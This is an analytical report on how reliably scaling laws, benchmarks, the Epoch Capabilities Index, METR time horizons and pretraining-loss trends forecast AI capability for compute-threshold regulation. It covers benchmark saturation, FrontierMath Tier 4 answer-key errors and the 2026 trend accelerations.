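Harm usually depends on completing the whole task. If an attack on a computer network needs 20 steps and the model gets the fourteenth wrong, the attacker may get nothing. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore the right measure of danger, though it can mislead researchers studying how models learn. By this measure, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.95 is 31 times as dangerous as one at 0.80.

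In principle, evaluators could use the smoother measure as an early warning by forecasting the accuracy on each step and calculating the success rate from it. But the calculation magnifies small errors. If they forecast an accuracy of 0.90 on each step of a 20-step task, they will predict a success rate of 12 percent. If the true accuracy is 0.92, the actual rate is 19 percent. On the same task, an error of 0.05 in the loss on each step changes the success rate by a factor of 2.7.

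Real steps are also unlikely to be independent and equally hard, so an evaluator who knows only a model's average accuracy could overestimate or underestimate how many tasks it will finish. The model will finish fewer than predicted if one step is much harder than the rest, and more if its mistakes cluster, so that some attempts go badly wrong and others are perfect.

A model with a 1.2 percent chance of finishing a 20-step task has a 69 percent chance of finishing it at least once in 100 independent tries. Repeated tries help an attacker much more when each result can be tested in private than when a failed attempt alerts the victim. The level of training compute at which a model becomes dangerous therefore depends on how many steps the task has and how many tries the user can make, and a threshold in FLOP accounts for neither.

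The dispute matters less for ranking models, because both sides expect larger models to do better and disagree about how abruptly they improve. Even so, Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3, which had used slightly more compute, was still close to guessing. They suggest that better training text or differences in design may explain the gap. Abilities that first appear in very large models can later appear in smaller ones, which changes the compute level a threshold is supposed to mark.

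### Forecasts of harder tasks

Most of the tasks so far asked a model to choose an answer or complete a short one. OpenAI made a more demanding forecast when it predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which the model must write a working function in the Python language. It fitted a power law to smaller models:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

OpenAI used smaller models to predict GPT-4's pass rate, the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed, from training compute. None of the smaller models used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training had finished and called them very accurate for the group of problems it chose to plot, though it gave no figure for the error. The predictions were almost as accurate for four other groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

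This was an impressive result, but OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems. The method needs every small model to solve a problem at least occasionally, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. A regulator is usually most interested in the tasks that small models never complete, and the method cannot forecast scores on those tasks. OpenAI also needed larger models to forecast the score than to forecast the loss, which it had done with only a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

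Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how far this kind of forecast can extrapolate. They point out that none of Gadre's 46 tasks required open-ended answers, so they used problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Their models came from Pythia, a public family that ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fitted a law to the models trained with less compute, predicted the score of the one trained with the most, and repeated this with different compute cut-offs for the fitted models.

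On GSM8K, with one or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts became reliable only once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The error in the logarithm of the pass rate then settled at around 10 percent, so a forecast pass rate of 5 percent would mean a true rate between 3.7 and 6.7 percent. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

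If the same limit holds for larger models, which nobody has shown, a forecast for a model at 10^26 FLOP would need test results from similar models at 10^24 FLOP or above. A leading developer has those results, but a legislature doesn't if it is setting a threshold for models several orders of magnitude beyond any it can test.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues also tried predicting the pass rate from the probability a model assigns to a correct written solution. The constants in this law were stable even when they were estimated from models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. The predictions were no more accurate overall, but the stability suggests that the relationship between that probability and the pass rate changes little with scale.

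*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs. The network takes the scores from the first fifth of a new run, together with the probabilities that the model being trained gives to tokens in a sample of text, and predicts the remaining scores. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual sigmoid formula. The comparison favoured the sigmoid, because Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate, so its 3.56 points include only the error from the second step, predicting scores from loss.

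The network's error varied from about half a point on HellaSwag to more than 5 points on BoolQ. The network also gives a range with each prediction that is meant to contain the true score 80 percent of the time, and it did so 77.6 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues used both the network and the sigmoid to predict which of two training runs would end with the higher score on a task. The network was right 76.6 percent of the time and the sigmoid 63.7 percent.

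About 90 percent of the improvement over the sigmoid came from using the run's own earlier scores, and only 10 percent from the detailed token probabilities. Because the method relies on those scores, it works well for a developer deciding whether to continue a run, but poorly for deciding in advance whether a run needs oversight. By the time a run of 10^26 FLOP is a fifth complete, it has used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. Hu and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and their largest model had 12 billion parameters.

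## Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

A benchmark score cannot exceed 100 percent, so once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark no longer shows which of them is better. Researchers call this saturation. The limits at 0 and 100 percent also make forecasts unreliable well before scores reach the top, because they bend the whole curve.

### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

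The sigmoid that Bhagia and colleagues fitted to task scores is flat at both ends because the questions in a benchmark vary in difficulty. Weak models can answer only the few easiest, and strong models have only a few hard ones left to gain. In its simplest form, called the logistic curve, the sigmoid is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. A model with C equal to D scores 50 percent.

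Suppose capability rises by one unit with every tenfold increase in training compute, and the smallest model starts four units below the benchmark's difficulty. The table compares the true scores with two straight-line forecasts. The early line passes through the scores of the first two models, and the middle line through the scores of 27 and 73 percent.

| Tenfold increases in compute | True score | Early line | Middle line |
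|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | |
| 2 | 11.9% | 7.7% | |
| 3 | 26.9% | 10.6% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 13.6% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 16.5% | 73.1% |
| 6 | 88.1% | 19.5% | 96.2% |
| 7 | 95.3% | 22.4% | 119.3% |

The early line reaches 50 percent only after more than 16 tenfold increases in compute, while the true curve reaches it after four. The 2021 forecast for MATH, which extended a line from scores of 5 to 7 percent, had the same weakness. The middle line is accurate for a while and then predicts an impossible score. Capability rose at a constant rate throughout, so these errors came from the measurement and not from a break in the relation between compute and capability.

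High scores are also hard to translate back into capability. On this curve, raising a score from 97 to 98 percent takes as much extra capability as raising it by about ten points in the middle. An evaluator would need roughly 1,900 questions to be 95 percent confident that two models at 97 and 98 percent really differ, but only about 180 for the same difference in capability in the middle of the curve.

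### Wrong answers in the answer key

If a tenth of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 90 percent. Anyone who assumes a ceiling of 100 will think that the model still has something to learn. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this on one of its tests by rescaling each score between the guessing rate and the real ceiling:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate)

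On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25 percent. If errors in the answer key lower the ceiling to 90 percent, a raw score of 81 percent is 86 percent of the way from guessing to the ceiling, but only 75 percent of the way if the ceiling is assumed to be 100. This correction requires knowing how many answers in the key are wrong, which can take years to find out on the hardest tests.

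### FrontierMath Tier 4

By late 2024, three years after its launch, MATH barely distinguished the leading models. Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians responded with FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems on which the first models scored under 2 percent. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest of these problems might stump AI for several years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4. Its contributors, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each turned a few weeks of research into one problem with a checkable answer. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

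Models had solved each of them at least once within 14 months. The early scores in the table come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the rest come from 量子位.

| Model's release | Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (launch of Tier 4) | Best model at the time | About 5% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
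| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Revised |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Revised |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Revised |

A straight line through the first two scores would have reached a little over 40 percent by September 2026. A line through the March and June 2026 scores would have passed 100 percent within a month. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated after GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem no earlier model had solved.

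Part of the jump between March and June came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final revision, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42 percent. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 had a wrong official answer, a flawless mathematician would have scored 62 percent on the original version, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent was already about three-fifths of that.

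The errors probably also distorted an earlier estimate of what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* treated the problems that no model had solved, even over many attempts, as a sign of the models' limits. Some of those problems must have counted as unsolved because the answer key was wrong.

The evidence that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage on FrontierMath is weak. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, which is an obvious reason to doubt its models' scores. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25 percent of those problems, compared with 55 percent of the rest.

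The revised test has only 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 percent corresponds to 40 of them and Claude Fable 5's 90.2 percent to 37. This three-problem gap is within ordinary sampling error.

### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and called a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the best score yet seen. They measured this with an index based on the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

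index = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference)

The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are so close that chance could explain their order, and near 0 when the scores are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues class values of at least 0.7 as high, and they found such values for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

The count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate. Suppose the best model scores 95 percent on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 92. Treating the test as if it had 20 questions gives an index of 0.86, which is high saturation. The usual calculation, with all 400, gives 0.05. When they tried the usual calculation on their data, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same one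 of five saturation classes, although their ranking changed little. The claim that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less reliable than the ranking.

The study provides weaker evidence about how quickly benchmarks saturate. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, and the data come from a single snapshot, so they can't show how long a benchmark typically lasts. They do suggest that many saturate within two years of release. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

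### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI's answer to saturation is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. It uses the logistic curve with one more constant:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Each model has a single capability, C, that applies to all benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own difficulty, D, and a constant, a, that sets how sharply its scores rise as capability increases. A program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the known scores. The method, called item response theory, comes from human testing, where examiners use it to compare people who took different tests.

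This formula corrects for the ceiling as long as some benchmarks are still hard enough. If a equals 1, two models with capabilities of 2 and 3 score 95 and 98 percent on an old benchmark with a difficulty of −1, and 38 and 62 percent on a newer one with a difficulty of 2.5. Under the formula, both pairs of scores correspond to the same one-unit difference in capability. The formula can also compare models that have no benchmark in common, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks.

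The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts the original GPT-4 at about 126. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Critics object that the size of a gap on this scale depends on the curve Epoch AI chose. With a logistic curve, going from 50 to 73.1 percent takes the same gain in capability as going from 98.2 to 99.3 percent. An S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution might fit the data about as well, but it would make the second gain 39 percent smaller than the first. Changing the curve would leave the models in nearly the same order but change the distances between them. The scale is therefore good enough for ranking models, but its dependence on the curve weakens any claim about how fast capability is growing, including the claim that the index has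 risen more steeply since reasoning models appeared.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores, and can even change which model ranks higher. On Epoch AI's separate index of software engineering benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164. People also tend to write new benchmarks for tasks that current models can partly do, and lately many of these have been in mathematics and programming. A model that is especially good at those subjects will look more capable in general than it is.

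### Measuring the newest models

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR is known for estimating a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate requires tasks that the model fails, and METR is running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its recently expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

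When a model completes most of even the longest tasks in a benchmark, the task length at which it would fail half the time is near or beyond the longest length tested, so it can only be estimated roughly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 13. Adding longer tasks would narrow the range, but METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so calibrating each one requires days of skilled work.

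METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that have no checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are far from saturated, but the results depend on the opinions of a few judges, so small differences between models are hard to establish.

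Benchmarks made of unsolved mathematical problems don't need judges, because a computer can check a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. A test can therefore fail to separate models at the bottom of its score range as well as at the top. The budget also matters. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, GPT-6 Astra raised its total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts.

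Whether a benchmark counts as saturated can depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out the rules of unfamiliar environments, with a score of 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score for a set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The same model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which it keeps only the notes it writes.

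### Proving that a model is behind

A developer that wants the European Commission to lift the systemic-risk duties must compare its model with the most advanced ones, but a saturated benchmark cannot show the difference between them. If its model solved 37 of Tier 4's private problems and the leader solved 40, the Commission could reasonably answer that the two might be equally good. The developer of a weaker model could therefore remain subject to the duties because the test was too easy.

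A test that is too hard could help an undeserving developer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on the Erdős problems, as a 2023 model probably would, yet it ranks among the world's strongest models on the ECI. A developer could also report the lower of two scores like those on ARC-AGI-3. The Commission would need to know the budget and set-up behind each result, and to require the same budget and set-up for both models.

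Benchmarks on which the leading models score in the middle of the range give much better evidence, and an index built partly from them can show a large gap clearly. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro an ECI of 149, with a 90 percent interval of 147 to 151. GPT-5.5 Pro, released a day earlier, has 162, with an interval of 159 to 165. If DeepSeek's model were over the compute threshold, DeepSeek would have a strong argument that it was well behind. Moonshot would have a harder time arguing this for Kimi K3, whose interval of 155 to 160 slightly overlaps Claude Fable 5's interval of 159 to 166. The overlap would weaken the evidence Moonshot could show the Commission, though it doesn't prove that the two models are equal.

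## Trends over time that changed slope

Epoch AI can also plot the best ECI score available at each date, and many forecasts of AI progress are lines drawn through such charts. The charts leave out compute, but legislators depend on them because the pace of progress determines how soon a compute threshold needs revising.

A chart of capability over time can change slope for two reasons. If developers increase training compute faster, capability will rise faster even if the relation between compute and capability stays the same. If they get more capability from each FLOP, the chart will bend in the same way, but increasingly capable models will fall under a fixed compute threshold. METR's time horizon, the ECI and OpenAI's pretraining loss have all started to improve faster at some point, and each time extrapolating the earlier trend would have underestimated progress.

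### METR's time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. For each model, they fitted a logistic curve relating its chance of success to task length, using tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019.

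Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. If horizons had kept doubling every 7 months, they would have reached 8 hours by November 2026. That month, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The old trend would not have reached 27 hours until late 2027.

The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks twice in between. In January 2026, it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31 (METR 2026). It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35 and 57 percent shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55 percent longer. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models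 had not changed.

The table shows the doubling times METR got from each set of tasks and what they imply for November 2026, starting from one hour in February 2025. The revised figure for 2019–2025 uses the original results for the oldest models.

| Period fitted | Original tasks | Implied horizon | Revised tasks | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 9 hours | 196 days | 9 hours |
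| Since 2023 | 165 days | 14 hours | 131 days | 29 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 57 hours | 89 days | About 140 hours |

The choice of starting year mattered more than the change of tasks. Epoch AI places a 40 percent acceleration in METR's series in October 2024, five months before the original paper, so it barely affected a line fitted to six years of data. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison supported the exponential shape but could not show that the fitted growth rate would soon be out of date.

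The estimated growth rate has not risen with every update. The doubling time reported in November, 3.6 months or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR had estimated in January for the period since 2024. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months since February 2025, it would have reached 57 hours, about twice what METR measured.

The first misses were small. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all from 2025, reached the task lengths predicted by the 7-month curve one to three months early. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between the old rate and the newer one for her forecast. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the best measured horizon was then about 5 hours, and that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year.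 She forecast 24 hours, with a 60 percent range of 15 to 40.

By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and she called her forecast of 24 hours much too conservative. But METR's November estimate was 27 hours, which is close to her forecast if the old and new tasks are comparable. In May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was then using, so for much of the year nobody could have checked the forecast properly.

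Uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks affects the trend less than it affects the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every task time by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but the public data are not enough to test this.

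Suppose a regulator in early 2025 had wanted to revise a threshold before models could complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. With a 7-month doubling time, models would reach that point in spring 2028. From 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach it in early 2027, so a revision scheduled for spring 2028 would come more than a year late.

A forecast that underestimates progress on METR's tasks can still lead a regulator to greatly overestimate how much ordinary work a company can safely hand over to AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at an 80 percent success rate with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success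 criteria, while real work often depends on background knowledge and other people.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up in April 2024 and was 90 percent faster over the following two years than over the previous two. In a separate analysis, it found that the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

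Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the break, although its estimated date is five months before OpenAI released the first one. A date estimated from a few noisy scores could easily be wrong by that much. The two analyses also make different comparisons, between two periods for the 90 percent figure and between two kinds of model for the 14 and 6 points.

In September 2024 the best non-reasoning model, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.7. A regulator who assumed scores would keep rising 6 points a year would have expected a best score of about 143 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The error of almost 20 points is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At the old rate, the best score would not have reached 162.5 until autumn 2029.

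Starting from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024, the newer rate gives 161 for June 2026, within two points of the true figure. For mid-November it gives about 167, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists a best score of 173. The organisation Globaia gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, apparently on the same scale, and asks whether the jump is a one-off, which can't be determined from a single score.

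Epoch AI also tested whether an accelerating curve predicts better than a straight line. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI took eight candidate curves:

- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with at most one break, whose position the data determine
- five curves that can steepen continuously, ranging from a gentle logarithmic one to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date

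The researchers first fitted each curve to ECI scores up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the later scores. They then added the next score, refitted all the curves, and repeated this to the end of the series. Their main measure was the root mean square error over the next six months, which gives large misses extra weight. They also checked whether removing individual scores changed which curve performed best.

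Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures tested: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On the fourth, built from programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, a single line predicted best. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions, so the acceleration may not extend to them. The fourth measure may also have had too little data to reveal a break, since it covered only about a year before reasoning models.

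Several of the steepening curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The precise rate matters because curves that agree over six months can be far apart after five years. The test also did not show that anyone could have predicted the break. No public reasoning model existed before September 2024, so a forecaster had no data to fit the second line to. Like the formula for broken scaling laws, the winning method is good at continuing a trend once the change has appeared.

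*nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the break in the industry's trend came mainly from OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and soon led the field, while Anthropic's rate of improvement stayed the same until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Because the two developers sped up at different times, the industry's trend has not doubled twice, and a line through the best scores doesn't show the large differences in how quickly each developer's models were improving.

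### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI had kept its loss figures private for years. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to support shared safety limits based on loss. OpenAI measured all 13 on the same held-out sample of its own code.

Two days later Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the series. Loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This means the average probability the model gives to the correct token (a geometric mean) rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 17 percent a year after it. METR puts the ratio between the two slopes at four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend, according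 to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The old line, extended from February, gives a fall of about 0.017 by mid-November. The new line gives a fall of about 0.12, which would have taken between five and six years at the old rate, or roughly three to eight years using the four-to-ten range.

The break may not have been so abrupt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them in February 2025 and April 2026. GPT-4.5 was unusually large, and its successors went back to higher losses. Some of the fall in early 2026 therefore brought losses back to a level OpenAI had already reached.

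A plot of loss against date also cannot show whether a scaling law broke. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, welcomed OpenAI's data but wanted to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). If OpenAI had suddenly begun training with far more compute, the loss could have dropped by the amount an unbroken scaling law predicts. Without the FLOP counts, a regulator can tell that a forecast based on dates failed, but not whether a forecast based on compute would have failed too.

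### What could explain the drop in loss

The simplest explanation is that several years of delayed research arrived at once. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. Solving the pretraining problem could have let OpenAI apply its accumulated improvements and use compute that it previously couldn't use well.

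The series fits this account, because loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, then fell quickly. Averaged over the four years from late 2022, the total fall on METR's two lines is a little under 0.05 a year, which is about twice the early rate rather than seven times. If the delayed research was responsible, a regulator who extends the steep line into 2027 will probably expect too much progress.

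Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, suggested that the chart's shape may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. A tokenizer that puts more text into each token gives the model more to predict at every step, which tends to raise the loss. If each token covered 5 percent more text, a loss of 0.50 would rise to about 0.525 with no change in the model's ability, which is a larger difference than a year of progress made at the old rate.

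An uncorrected tokenizer change could have hidden progress in 2024 and made the first line too flat, but it could not have caused a fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Measuring loss on code is a more serious concern, because a developer can lower that loss by training on more code. Lourie and colleagues had already found that measuring loss on code instead of web text could change which models appeared to perform better at a given loss. OpenAI could test this by publishing the same models' losses on several other kinds of text.

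AI systems may also be speeding up AI research. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

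METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this reasoning. METR also thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic had simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, when coding agents were much weaker.

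The evidence about Anthropic concerns performance on tasks, so it is little direct help in explaining OpenAI's loss. Delayed research is the better-supported explanation for the drop in that loss, although AI assistance could have contributed. If a backlog of research caused the drop, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas AI assistance could keep it falling quickly.

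### Anthropic's curve and the missing break in the ECI

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 work on scaling laws, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December 2026. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the change was less marked than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat. That difference fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up. Because Anthropic used different data, the apparent speed-up in its curve is some evidence that the change was not purely a measurement artefact, but the two companies' slopes can't be compared directly.

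The series runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's internal capability measure.

It also reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. They included models that advanced the frontier. Unless later training brings their totals above 10^26 FLOP, most of these models fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. A regulator who expected the strongest new capabilities to come from training runs above 10^26 FLOP would have been monitoring the wrong runs.

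Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in pretraining loss and in how well they use longer answers. Better use of extra tokens can raise benchmark scores even when pretraining loss hardly changes, and both indexes let models write as much as they need.

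In a hypothetical example, the ECI rises by 14 points a year. Before 2026, 12 of those points come from better use of long reasoning and 2 from lower loss. Afterwards, 5 come from reasoning and 9 from lower loss. The index would continue in a straight line even though the main source of progress had changed. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured the two shares. It is consistent with one pair of models, however. o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but a capability score of 149 instead of 127. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes that gain largely to reinforcement learning.

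Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) still calls loss "an excellent research tool" because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But an official who judged OpenAI's finished models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 by loss alone would have concluded that progress had almost stopped, while the ECI rose from 126 to 153. The ECI, in turn, did not reveal the sudden improvement in pretraining in early 2026.

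## Capability gained without larger training runs

A developer can make a model more capable without a larger training run by adding reinforcement learning to an existing model, letting it reason for longer, training it on a larger model's answers, or using a better training method. Capability then rises by more than would be expected from the official FLOP count, which sometimes does not rise at all. Compute thresholds, however, are based on the assumption that a more capable model needs more training compute.

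### Reinforcement learning on an old base

OpenAI builds its reasoning models on top of ordinary pretrained ones. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes the process as RL on problems a computer can grade and fine-tuning on high-quality data. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on this later training, so two models can have the same pretraining loss and very different abilities.

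The table's figures for four OpenAI models come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article that Claude wrote. The capability scores are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they may differ slightly from Epoch AI's own.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
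| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that rate, o3's loss advantage of 0.002 over GPT-4o would add less than one point, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. The comparison is rough because GPT-4.5 also had some training after pretraining, but most of o3's gain almost certainly came from somewhere other than pretraining. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

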